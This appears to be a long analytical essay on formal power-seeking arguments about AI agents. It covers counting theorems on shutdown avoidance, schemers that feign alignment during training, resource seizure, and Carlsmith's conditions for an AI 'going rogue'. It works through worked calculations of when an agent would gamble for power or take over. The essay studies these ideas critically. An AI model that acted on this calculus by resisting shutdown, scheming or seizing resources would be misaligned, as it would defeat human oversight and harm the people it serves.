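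The economist Kenneth Arrow insisted on a ranking that covers every pair of menus. Foster explains that Arrow values a menu much as in Kreps's formula, by the average utility of its best option across the person's possible tastes. If Kamala values *w* at 5 and *z* at −3 in her dancing mood, and at −5 and 3 in her fighting mood, and the moods are equally likely, then each film on its own has an average value of 0. If we multiply all the utilities in her fighting mood by ten, the averages become −22.5 for *w* and 13.5 for *z*, although her choices in each mood would stay the same.

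Arrow's ranking therefore depends on how we compare the strength of preferences across moods, as well as on how likely each mood is. Foster shows that it reduces to counting options if all orderings of the options are equally likely and each option's utility is the number of options it beats or ties with, including itself. He regards these assumptions as unrealistic.

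## Is an even spread over possible goals a fair picture of ignorance?

A forecaster who treats every ordering of the options as equally likely is usually relying on the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities the same probability when there is no reason to think one likelier than another. But the probabilities it gives depend on how you divide up the possibilities.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or end up in one of two other states. If each of the three is equally likely to be its favourite, it shuts down with probability 1/3. But shutdown could also be described as ten harmless states that differ only in which light stays on. If each of the resulting twelve states is equally likely to be the favourite, the probability of shutdown rises to 10/12, or 83 per cent, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about the agent.

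*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an online post, uses an old puzzle called Bertrand's paradox to argue that there is no single natural way to divide up the possibilities. In the puzzle, an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and you have to find the probability that a random chord of the circle is longer than a side of the triangle. If you pick the chord's two ends at random, the answer is 1/3. If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If you pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4. Each method spreads probability evenly over something different, so "a random chord" has no definite meaning until you say how you will pick it. The post argues that the same is true of "a random goal".

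### Dreamland

Thorstad turns the ten harmless states into an objection to Turner and colleagues. Shutdown did badly under their theorem because it was a single state that led only to itself. Thorstad replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of states. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do outside. So by the same theorem, most reward functions favour going to Dreamland.

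Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then designers could remove the danger simply by telling their machines about Dreamland. Or they could reply that any sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad has a good deal of sympathy for this reply, but he points out that it means giving up the argument from counting states. If a thousand ways of counting sheep are no more attractive than the single state of being switched off, then the fact that shutdown is only one state is no reason to expect agents to avoid it.

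The reply seems right, but the forecaster can still make predictions, which depend on how closely an agent's utilities for similar states are correlated. In the earlier example of ten harmless states and two others, suppose all twelve utilities follow the same normal distribution. If they are independent, the agent's favourite is one of the ten with probability 83 per cent. If the utilities of the ten have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, the probability is a little under 50 per cent, and if they are always equal it is 33 per cent. A defender of Turner and colleagues could argue that the futures open to a running machine differ in ways that agents care about, while the ways of being switched off don't. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what agents care about, and the symmetry assumption was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

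### Could the agent easily have wanted something else?

Even if everyone agrees on the list of outcomes, Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by counting rearranged goals. He uses Turner and colleagues' illustration, which has a starting state, a shutdown state, and three states in each of two rooms. His agent values shutdown at 3, two states on the left at 2, two on the right at 1, and everything else at 0, so it shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s on the right would make the agent go right instead, and swapping it with a 2 on the left would make it go left. If the eight values were assigned at random, the 3 would land on shutdown only one time in eight. But the other arrangements don't affect what this agent does, because it acts on the values it has.

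Thorstad argues that counting the rearrangements of an agent's value function doesn't show that slightly different training could easily have given it one of them, or that its designers were lucky. He uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a man who enjoys robbing old ladies and hates helping them, but he doesn't think he could easily have become that man, even with different parents and a different upbringing. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three-quarters of the arrangements make some crime the favourite, but listing more crimes doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

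But the example is convincing because we know a lot about how people acquire their values. Thorstad also says that a superintelligent machine, even with imperfect moral learning and training data, would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This is a strong claim about machine learning, and Turner and colleagues' model can neither support nor refute it because it doesn't represent learning. He has a stronger case when he says that the count doesn't show how easily an agent's goals could have been different.

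### Decision rules that don't optimise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the count doesn't require agents to optimise anything. They consider any decision rule with an adjustable parameter, such as a list of utilities. The rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes, *A*, to another, *B*, if some relabelling turns every parameter setting that favours *A* into one that favours *B*. If *n* relabellings do this, and no two of them produce the same setting, then at least *n* times as many settings favour *B* as favour *A*.

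In their simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If the utilities are 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, a utility maximiser chooses death. Swapping the 10 with either of the other numbers makes it choose a fruit instead, so *n* is 2. The table compares this rule with some others, assuming that no two utilities are equal.

| Decision rule | Settings that favour survival |
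|---|---|
| Take the outcome with the highest utility | 2 in 3 |
| Take the outcome with the lowest utility | 2 in 3 |
| Pick an outcome at random, ignoring utilities | all |
| Die if a number from 1 to 6 is set to 1, otherwise survive | 5 in 6 |
| Always die | none |

All the rules except the last are retargetable. An agent that always picks what it likes least avoids death just as often as one that always picks what it likes best, so the result depends little on rationality.

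Another of their examples shows why it matters whether the parameter sets rewards for actions or for outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions, and in this example it dies unless it first moves down. If the rule assigns a reward to each action and takes the best, four-fifths of the parameter's settings (ignoring ties) favour some other action, and the player dies. If the rule instead assigns rewards to where the player ends up, most settings favour going down. The forecaster can choose between these two ways of dividing the possibilities by finding out which one matches how the agent decides, rather than by taste.

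Turner and Tadepalli also speculated that better learning algorithms would be easier to redirect by changing their rewards. The DQN algorithm couldn't find its way out of the game's first room, so no choice of rewards could make it leave. An algorithm that explores well can learn to fetch a sword from another room if the sword earns more reward than the key in the first room. They inferred that once training methods were good enough, most reward settings would produce agents that seek power in the real world.

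This removes one idealisation, but it doesn't answer Thorstad. Dreamland still has more outcomes than the rest of the world, so a retargetable agent still tends to go there. The theorem also counts settings without regard to who chooses them. If whoever sets the number in the fourth rule always sets it to 1, the player always dies, although five settings in six would have saved it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem "designer neutrality". A theorem that leaves out the designers' choices shows at most that designers need to use some judgment. They may well find it hard to choose a good reward function, he says, but that needs a separate argument.

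### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the model by replacing the set of all possible goals with the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They call this the training-compatible goal set. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The agent's behaviour in training fit both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

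Their theorem concerns an agent that meets a new situation and can either shut down or carry on. If it shuts down, it gets the shutdown state's reward once and nothing afterwards. If it carries on, it can visit some states again and again. They assume that no reward is negative and that the agent cares enough about the future for repeat visits to count for more than a single visit.

If shutting down is optimal for some goal, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any of these revisitable states. If the shutdown state's reward is swapped with that of a revisitable state, the agent does better by carrying on and collecting the larger reward repeatedly. Each of the *n* revisitable states gives a different swap, so for every goal that makes shutting down optimal, there are at least *n* that make carrying on better. The agent never visited any of these states in training, so Krakovna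 and Kramar conclude that the swapped goals are training-compatible too. If training picks one of the compatible goals at random, the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 80 per cent when *n* is 4.

The step about unvisited states has a gap, because an agent may have left a state unvisited by choice. If it walked past an open door a thousand times in training, its goal can't have made going through worthwhile, so its behaviour tells us something about the reward on the other side. Swapping a large reward into that room would make a compatible goal incompatible with that behaviour. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't get from the new situation back to the training states, but they also need to assume that it couldn't have got from the training states to the new states where the larger reward ends up.

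The assumption about negative rewards also matters. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay in one other state for ever, with a discount rate of 0.9, so that staying is worth ten times that state's reward. If that reward and the one-off reward for shutting down are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent shuts down only 5 per cent of the time. If they are uniform between −1 and 0, it shuts down 95 per cent of the time, because staying brings a negative reward at every step. The zero point matters here, although it is arbitrary in an ordinary utility function, because an agent that has shut down gets exactly zero from then on.

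Thorstad complained that the earlier model left out training, and this one includes it. But training gives no information about any of the options in the situation where the agent has to choose, so the forecaster goes back to an even spread. The old lady example suggests that this is often wrong. Someone who has never had the chance to rob anyone doesn't have random views about robbery, because his views on other matters carry over. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the theorem replaces one idealisation, optimality, with another, training-compatibility. According to the paper, it is still an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost.

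Good behaviour in training might also be weaker evidence of a system's goals than it is in the model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argued that a capable system with undesirable goals would behave well in training because it expected its supervisors to penalise anything else. It would then earn high rewards, and training would reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. Such a system could have almost any far-reaching goal and still do well in training. But this was a prediction about future systems, and it depends on the system already having such a goal and understanding its own situation.

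### Do counting arguments prove too much?

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith used this idea in a counting argument about "schemers", meaning systems that pretend to share their designers' aims during training so as to gain power later. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer could have almost any goal. In that sense there are more high-scoring schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one. (Carlsmith himself preferred a looser version, on which the many ways of ending up with a schemer should only make us take the possibility seriously.)

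Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. A neural network has to learn something fairly specific to answer new questions correctly, while a network that has only memorised its training examples can do anything on new ones. There are therefore more ways to memorise than to learn, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce networks that memorise.

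Belrose and Pope work out what this would mean for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers after training on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of ways to get those 992 right and answer the rest anyhow has more than 430 million digits, and practically all of them get most new sums wrong. If training picked among them evenly, the network would have essentially no chance of learning to add, but networks do learn to add. Bad networks can be built, so their absence can't be the explanation. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on anything else. The internal settings of these networks were often close to those of networks that worked well.

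Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference. They say it works for dice because people make dice to be fair. They also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version, which lets us spread probability evenly only over whatever is most fundamental in explaining the rest. This version would save the argument about schemers if a machine's goals explained its behaviour. They think the behaviour explains the goals, because a network learns many habits of behaviour and a goal is a convenient summary of them.

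The parody shows that we can't go from "most functions that fit the data have this property" to "training will probably produce this property", but it doesn't show that schemers are rare. Belrose and Pope's estimate of perhaps 0.1 per cent for scheming that arises spontaneously therefore needs further support. They briefly offer some. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it picks up a subtle cue that it could now succeed. Whether that tendency is good evidence about a system capable of long-term planning is a separate question.

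Turner's view of his theorems changed over the same period. In his 2022 dissertation, he wrote that they suggested an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most possible goals conflict with ours. But that year he also argued that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce agents that try to maximise reward, a point that he and Tadepalli mention in a footnote. By 2024 he was describing both of his main papers on the subject as irrelevant counting arguments, and regretted the thousands of hours he had spent proving such theorems. He didn't question the proofs, but he no longer thought that a count of reward functions showed what a trained network would do. He explicitly excluded systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously, so he wasn't offering a general assurance that machines won't seek power.

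### Weighting goals by simplicity

Several people who discussed Belrose and Pope's essay thought that the parody should have counted parameter settings instead of behaviours. A neural network's parameters are the numbers its behaviour depends on, and many different settings produce the same behaviour. Far more settings produce simple patterns than complicated ones, so if we spread probability evenly over the settings, we should expect networks to learn to add.

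A list of ten binary digits illustrates this. If three digits are enough to specify a goal, the other seven can be anything, so 2⁷ = 128 lists specify it. If a goal needs seven digits, only three are free, so 2³ = 8 lists specify it. A random list is therefore 16 times as likely to specify the simpler goal. Each extra digit a goal needs halves its probability, which is why one participant called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin".

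Giving simpler goals more weight can greatly change a prediction about power. Suppose an agent cares about just one of nine outcomes, one of which is shutdown. An even spread gives shutdown a probability of 1/9, or 11 per cent. But if shutdown can be specified in two binary digits and each of the other outcomes takes five, shutdown has a weight of 1/4 and the other eight together have a weight of 8 × 1/32, which is also 1/4. The probability of shutdown therefore rises to 50 per cent. Permutation symmetry fails because swapping the utilities of two outcomes can turn a simple goal into a complicated one, which has less weight.

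The forecaster still has to say what counts as simple. A language with a short word for some other outcome would give that outcome the advantage. Kolmogorov complexity, the standard theoretical measure, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing, and it too depends somewhat on the programming language. Belrose agreed that neural networks are biased towards simple functions, but wrote that she would be shocked if this bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

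How likely schemers seem also depends on the measure. The participant who equated counting with simplicity argued that an instruction to pursue whatever goal is at hand is shorter than one that names helpfulness, so a bias towards short descriptions favours strange goals. He allowed that a bias towards quick computation works against schemers, because a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, but he thought this effect might be tiny. Nobody in the exchange had measured either effect.

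### How did the agent get its goals?

Counting the possible goals of each kind gives a forecaster only part of what she needs. She also needs to know how likely the process that produces the agent is to give it a typical goal of each kind. The odds that the agent has one kind of goal rather than another are the ratio of the counts multiplied by the ratio of these likelihoods. If there are a thousand harmful goals for every harmless one, an even spread gives a harmless goal about one chance in a thousand. But if training is 10,000 times as likely to produce a given harmless goal as a given harmful one, the odds become ten to one in favour of a harmless goal.

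In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one commenter argued that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of almost any space of goals, unless someone built a lot of very specific information into it. The post's author replied with an example from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet evolution produces clever animals with legs quite easily. The commenter was right that something has to supply the specific information, but a selection process can do that, and you can't judge how hard it is from the size of the space.

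So the forecaster needs to know what the process rewards and how what an agent learns in one situation carries over to others. She can sometimes find this out by experiment. A participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that the CoinRun agent stopped ignoring the coin once researchers moved it around in only a couple of per cent of the training levels. A vast number of odd rules would have fitted those levels equally well, but the agent learned none of them. One simple agent in a video game is weak evidence about a machine that can plan and understands that it is in training. Still, the result is evidence about the process, which a count of possible goals can't provide.

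Information of this kind improves the prediction but makes the thesis less general. Tarsney notes that a result that depends on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals gives only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. If a forecaster expects a machine to seek power because she knows how its designers trained it, her prediction may not apply to a machine trained differently. Tarsney's result about interiority is an exception, because it holds whether the forecaster spreads her probabilities evenly, weights them by simplicity or gets them from a study of training.

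## What must be known to predict that an agent will seek resources?

A forecaster who doesn't know how an agent got its goals might still assume something about their structure, such as that the agent values what happens in one place independently of what happens in another. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses assumptions of this sort to prove that an agent will take resources from places it doesn't care about.

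### A world of regions

Their model divides the universe into a finite number of regions. At each step, every region is in some state, and the agent chooses an action for it. A fixed rule then determines the region's next state from its current state and the action. Nothing happens by chance, and the agent carries out the best possible plan.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions at each step. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and a second rule determines what it gets back. Resources can include energy, a machine that turns one material into another, or a spacecraft the agent needs to affect distant regions. The regions influence one another only through this shared pool. Each region's state when the agent stops has a utility, and the agent's total utility is the sum of these.

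Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions in a region a "cheap lunch" if it uses up none of the resources the agent puts in and yields some new ones. They have in mind things like solar panels, which eventually return the energy it took to make them. Their formal definition is stricter, because it requires the agent to have back everything it put in after every step. They then prove three theorems about when the agent will take resources from a region. The first two concern a region whose state doesn't affect the agent's utility.

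The first theorem shows that at least one of the agent's best plans takes resources from the region if the region offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the agent's best plan leaves idle. This means only that the agent loses nothing by taking them. The second theorem shows that every best plan takes resources from the region if the new resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. The third theorem extends this to an agent that does care about the region, if the improvement elsewhere is greater than the difference in value between the region's best and worst states.

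In their toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, though it may value them more in some regions than in others. It can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1.

Suppose region *H* contains two 1s and two 0s, region *G* contains four 0s, and the agent starts without energy. A 1 is worth 1 in *H* and 3 in *G*. Using *G* alone, the agent could burn two bits and switch the other two to 1, which gives 6. If it burns all of *H*, it can switch all four bits in *G*, which gives 12. The gain of 6 exceeds 4, the most that *H* could be worth, so the third theorem applies. The agent burns *H* completely, because the best plan that keeps the 1s in *H* gives 11.

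If a 1 in *G* is worth only 1.5, the improvement is 3 and the theorem no longer applies. The agent keeps the two 1s in *H* but still burns the two 0s for fuel. In this toy universe, an agent changes a region whether or not it cares about it, since it rearranges the regions it cares about and strips the others for resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask the reader to imagine that humans live in *H* and have their own preferences about its bits.

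### Which assumptions do the work?

The proofs restrict the agent's goals, even though they don't specify what it wants in any particular region. They assume that it cares only about the final states, not how long it takes to reach them or what it does on the way. Gallow points out that this makes the decision small-world. The model excludes his example of a machine that would rather keep calculating π than stop to collect atoms. It also excludes an agent that values one region more when another is undisturbed, because the model adds the regions' utilities together.

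The second and third theorems also require the agent to have a use for more resources than it can get elsewhere. Whether it does depends on its goals as well as its surroundings. In the Bit Universe there is nearly always another 0 to switch, so the agent can nearly always use more energy. An agent that wanted only three 1s would soon have enough energy.

The paper's summary, that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources", is also stronger than what the theorems prove, which is that every best plan includes at least one action that yields new resources. That action could be as small as picking an apple. The stronger claim comes from the toy example and an argument about the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds about a hundred million joules in plants and other living matter. Space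 contains far more energy, but they point out that an agent could take both. A richer source is indeed no reason to ignore a poorer one that is still worth using, but whether it is worth using depends on how much the agent wants the extra energy and what else it cares about.

Thorstad classifies the model's conclusion as a claim about trade-offs between values. He thinks such a claim, if true, might support a prediction of catastrophe, but the support wouldn't come from the idea that power is useful for most goals. The third theorem supports his view, since it compares how much the agent cares about one region with how much it could gain in the others.

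### If more is always better

A forecaster can make some predictions by assuming only that the agent prefers more resources to less. Resources are worth whatever the agent could achieve with them, so having more can't be worse if the agent can throw the excess away. Assuming that more is always strictly better is a stronger claim, because it requires the agent to have a use for every extra unit.

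Suppose the agent can choose among these four options.

| Option | Units of resources |
|---|---|
| *A* | even chance of 20 or 40 |
| *B* | even chance of 10 or 40 |
| *C* | 30 for certain |
| *D* | even chance of 10 or 70 |

*A* is better than *B* for every agent that prefers more to less. For any amount, *A* is at least as likely as *B* to provide that much or more, and for some amounts, such as 20, it is more likely. Economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. It doesn't determine whether such an agent prefers *A* or *C*, because *C* is more likely to provide at least 30 but only *A* can provide 40.

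The forecaster can settle that choice if she also knows that the agent is risk-averse, meaning that each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before. She now compares how far each option falls short of a given target on average. For a target of 30, *C* never falls short, while *A* falls short by 10 half the time, or 5 on average. For a target of 40, both fall short by 10 on average. *C*'s average shortfall is never larger than *A*'s for any target, and is smaller for some. This is called second-order stochastic dominance, and it implies that every risk-averse agent that prefers more to less will choose *C* over *A*.

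Neither test settles the choice between *C* and *D*. For a target of 30, *C* has the smaller average shortfall, but for a target of 70, *D* falls short by 30 on average and *C* by 40. Some risk-averse agents therefore prefer *C* and others *D*. An agent whose utility is the square root of the amount prefers *D*, with an expected utility of 5.76 against 5.48 for *C*, while an agent whose utility is the natural logarithm prefers *C*, with 3.40 against 3.28 for *D*. To predict this choice, the forecaster has to know how risk-averse the agent is.

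She also can't assume that an agent is risk-averse at all. If an agent only wants to build a telescope and needs 100 units to do it, 99 units are useless to it, so it would trade them for any chance of getting 100.

### The price of power

Seeking power is usually a gamble like this. Tarsney considers an agent that can settle for a weaker position or try for a stronger one. If it tries, it has a probability *p* of ending up with an outcome it likes less than either position. He notes that if the stronger position extends the weaker one in every direction (a condition called interiority), any agent with a preference among the outcomes will try for it when *p* is small enough.

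We can work out how small. Let *S* be the value of the stronger position to the agent, *W* the value of the weaker one, and *B* the value of the bad outcome. Trying is worth (1 − *p*)*S* + *pB*, which is greater than *W* when

*p* < (*S* − *W*)/(*S* − *B*).

The top of the fraction is what the agent gains from the stronger position, and the bottom is how much better that position is than the bad outcome. All three values depend on the agent's goals.

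In an earlier example, an agent with an even lottery over three outcomes could gain the ability to move 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other, at some risk of getting its worst outcome. On a scale from 0 for an agent's worst outcome to 1 for its best, the ability adds 0.1 for every agent, and the lottery alone is worth between 0.33 and 0.67. The highest risk an agent will accept is therefore between 13 and 23 per cent. A forecaster who knows only that an agent prefers some outcomes to others can predict that it will accept a risk of 13 per cent and refuse one of 24 per cent.

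She can be this precise only because every agent gains the same amount. Usually the risk that agents will accept varies much more. If the stronger position is worth 1 and the bad outcome 0, an agent that values the weaker position at 0.1 will accept a risk of up to 90 per cent, but one that values it at 0.95 will accept only up to 5 per cent. And if the stronger position merely includes the weaker one, some agents will have no use for what it adds and won't accept any risk. We can predict more firmly when agents won't take a risk. Tarsney points out that no agent would run a risk to reach a position that offered only lotteries it already had.

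### One per cent or everything

Suppose an agent controls 1 per cent of all resources and can gamble for the rest. If it succeeds, it has everything, and if it fails, it keeps only 0.01 per cent. Rearranging the formula gives the chance of success it needs before it will try:

(*u*(1) − *u*(0.01))/(*u*(100) − *u*(0.01)).

If utility is the square root of the agent's percentage share, this is (1 − 0.1)/(10 − 0.1), or about 9 per cent. The table gives the same quantity for several kinds of agent.

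| How utility depends on the share of resources | Chance of success required |
|---|---|
| Zero for anything less than everything | any chance at all |
| Proportional to the share | 1% |
| Square root of the share | 9% |
| Proportional up to a share of 2%, then constant | 50% |
| Logarithm of the share | 50% |
| Minus one divided by the share | 99% |
| Constant from a share of 1% upwards | never gambles |

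All of these agents would prefer a larger share if they could get it safely and without giving anything up, except the last, which would be indifferent. But one will gamble on even the slimmest chance of success, while another will refuse to gamble even at very good odds. So even if we know that an agent would like more resources, we still know almost nothing about the risks it will take to get them.

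Knowing that the agent is risk-averse helps a little, because it would then need at least the 1 per cent chance of success that the second agent requires. The forecaster also needs to know how much the agent would keep if it failed. If it kept only 0.0001 per cent, the agent with logarithmic utility would need a 67 per cent chance of success instead of 50, but the one whose utility is proportional to its share would still need only 1 per cent.

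The agent's starting share also matters. Suppose it starts with 25 per cent and would be left with 0.25 per cent if it failed. It would need a 25 per cent chance of success if its utility is proportional to its share, 47 per cent if its utility follows the square root, and 77 per cent if it is logarithmic. In each case the agent needs better odds than when it had only 1 per cent, because it has more to lose and less to gain.

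### Delay

Acquiring resources also takes time, which the agent could have spent pursuing its goal directly. Suppose Gallow's machine calculates a fixed number of digits of π each year, and could stop for five years to build hardware that would double its speed. If its goal is to calculate as many digits as possible within *T* years, stopping is worthwhile only if 2(*T* − 5) is greater than *T*, which is true when *T* is more than ten.

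An agent without a deadline may still care less about later results. If the machine runs forever and values each digit at γ times one calculated a year earlier, stopping to get the new hardware is worthwhile only if 2γ⁵ is greater than 1, so γ must be above 0.87. With a lower γ, the machine will keep calculating on its old hardware, even though it would accept the new hardware if it could get it without stopping.

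Delay and risk can reinforce each other. The agent in the second row of the table gains utility each year in proportion to its share of resources. If its gamble for everything takes twenty years, and it gains no utility from its resources in the meantime, the chance of success it needs for the gamble to be worthwhile depends on γ as follows.

| Value of each year relative to the one before (γ) | Chance of success required |
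|---|---|
| very close to 1 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 87% |
| 0.75 | never gambles |

An impatient agent can therefore be as reluctant to gamble as a very risk-averse one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's assumption that only final states count is important because it rules out impatience. Their agent puts no value on anything that happens before it stops, so it loses nothing by waiting.

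### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks prediction becomes easier when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can have whatever it likes best, so on a scale from 0 to 1 this position is worth 1 to every agent. It includes every other position, and it extends in every direction any position from which the agent can't completely rule out even one outcome. Absolute power is better than either a veto or a boost, so the difficulty of comparing those two doesn't arise.

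In the formula, *S* is now 1 for every agent. If the bad outcome is also the agent's worst, then *B* is 0, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − *W*. The forecaster no longer needs to know what the agent would do with the power, but she still needs to know how well the agent expects to do without it.

Suppose there are a hundred outcomes, and an agent that doesn't seek power faces an even lottery over all of them. If it wants only one outcome and finds the others worthless, *W* is 0.01, and it will risk its worst outcome for absolute power even if its chance of failing is almost 99 per cent. If it dislikes only one outcome and is equally happy with the other ninety-nine, *W* is 0.99, and it still prefers absolute power to the lottery but will accept no more than a 1 per cent chance of failing.

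Tarsney accepts that probably no agent will ever have absolute power in the strict sense, but replies that the value of a position changes smoothly with the lotteries it offers, so being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is nearly as attractive as absolute power. This is correct, but the small difference can matter to an agent that is already content. Suppose the agent can make any outcome 99 per cent likely, and the remaining 1 per cent goes to the outcome it likes least. That position is worth 0.99, so the agent that dislikes only one outcome gains nothing from it.

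He himself says that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless they can already expect something very desirable without it, or the downsides of seeking it are very large. He thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence about what agents will do in a world where nobody can get close to absolute power, and where seeking power is dangerous and means giving up things like "a quiet, carefree, private life".

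If outcomes record how the agent came to power, seizing control also rules out every outcome in which the agent never seized it. Tarsney mentions that absolute power is arguably impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough, but his appeal to near certainty doesn't help here, because a seizure reduces the chance of those outcomes to zero. An agent that cares about how it came to power may refuse near-absolute power even if it could have it without any risk.

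### Some power or all of it

Thorstad thinks the usual argument for danger from artificial agents depends on a premise he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. This is much stronger than the claim that they will pursue power. He observes that most people pursue money, but far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He doesn't think this is only because they expect to fail, since most people find the idea of ruling the world rather unappealing.

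Two agents can start out alike and stop at very different points. Suppose an agent with 1 per cent of all resources can try to double its share, and can try again after each success until it has everything. Each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of failure, which ends the process and leaves the agent with 0.01 per cent. If its utility is proportional to its share, every attempt is worth making, so it carries on until it fails or has everything. It needs seven successes in a row to get everything, and the chance of that is 48 per cent.

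An agent with logarithmic utility also makes the first three attempts. Each doubling adds the same amount to its utility, but it has more to lose each time. It stops at 8 per cent, because another attempt is no longer worth the risk. A prediction that both agents would seek more resources would be right, even though only one of them tries to take everything.

This example leaves out any objection the agents might have to what they would need to do. Thorstad complains that many of the power-seeking theorems consider agents without much moral understanding or motivation. He allows that a real system's morals may be imperfect, as his own are, but says that someone has to argue that they will be bad enough for it to disempower humanity. Gallow points out that a cost is whatever the agent doesn't want. So even if we knew exactly how much energy and time seizing power would take, we wouldn't know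 how great a cost that would be to the agent.

### Carlsmith's conditions

Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, sets out the conditions under which a machine would "go rogue", meaning seek power in problematic ways its designers didn't intend. He groups them into agency, motivation and incentives.

The conditions on agency are that the machine can make plans and choose between them, that its plans drive its behaviour, that it sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and that it considers plans for seeking power. An expected-utility maximiser meets these conditions by definition, but a real system may not. Carlsmith gives the example of a language model that can write a decent business plan without choosing its words for their predicted consequences.

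The machine has to care at least a little about how its actions affect the world. It also has to care about a period long enough for it to acquire power and then use it. A machine that must finish a programming task in ten minutes might benefit from more computing power but have no time to steal it.

The remaining conditions concern incentives, which Carlsmith thinks people often analyse too loosely. He compares the machine's best plan for going rogue with its best alternative, because power could help with some of what the machine wants without making going rogue the better choice. Besides the chance of success, he identifies four things that affect the choice: how satisfied the machine would be if it didn't go rogue, how much it wants what it would gain, how much it objects to what it would have to do, and how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt.

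His example is an employee who could steal ten million dollars by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but would have to live abroad under a false name. We can add invented numbers to see how the four things combine. Suppose her present life is worth 0.6 to her, life abroad with the money 0.9, and a failed attempt 0.1, and that her dislike of lying and stealing subtracts 0.1 whether or not she succeeds. Trying is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 she has now, so she doesn't try.

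The chance of success she would need is

(0.6 + 0.1 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 75 per cent.

This is the earlier formula with her dislike of the act added to the value of her present life. If that dislike were greater than 0.3, she wouldn't steal even if she were sure to succeed. (Carlsmith himself doesn't assume that the agent strictly maximises expected value, and he warns that its attitudes to the different parts of a plan may not separate this neatly.)

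He expects the conditions on agency and motivation to hold by default, or nearly so, because companies want machines that can manage long, complicated projects. He finds the condition on time horizon harder to judge, since many useful tasks are short, but a machine could come to care about the distant future without anyone intending it. He thinks the case for the condition on incentives is much less clear.

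In his view, the traditional argument avoided this problem because it was about a hypothetical machine that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a machine could almost ignore the consequences of failure, and if it objected to one method, it could probably find another that it didn't mind. It would then only have to compare the world it could have by taking over with the world it would have otherwise, and even a small advantage would be enough reason to take over. He adds, though, that if designers really could instil a long list of objections, including one to taking over at all, the machine might not find an acceptable way to do it.

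Carlsmith's easy takeover simplifies the prediction by making *p* close to zero, so the agent needs only a tiny gain. Tarsney's near-absolute power simplifies it by making *S* close to 1, so the gain is large for any agent that isn't already doing well. Neither simplification applies to an agent with only a modest chance of a modest amount of power.

### Agents that are easily satisfied

Carlsmith also uses his framework to look for ways to prevent a machine from going rogue. Designers could change what it wants, or they could change its options, for example by making an attempt to go rogue less likely to succeed or by giving the machine more of what it wants when it cooperates. Rewarding cooperation in this way raises *W* in the formula, and it works best on an agent that is easy to satisfy, like the one in the table whose utility stops rising at 1 per cent of all resources.

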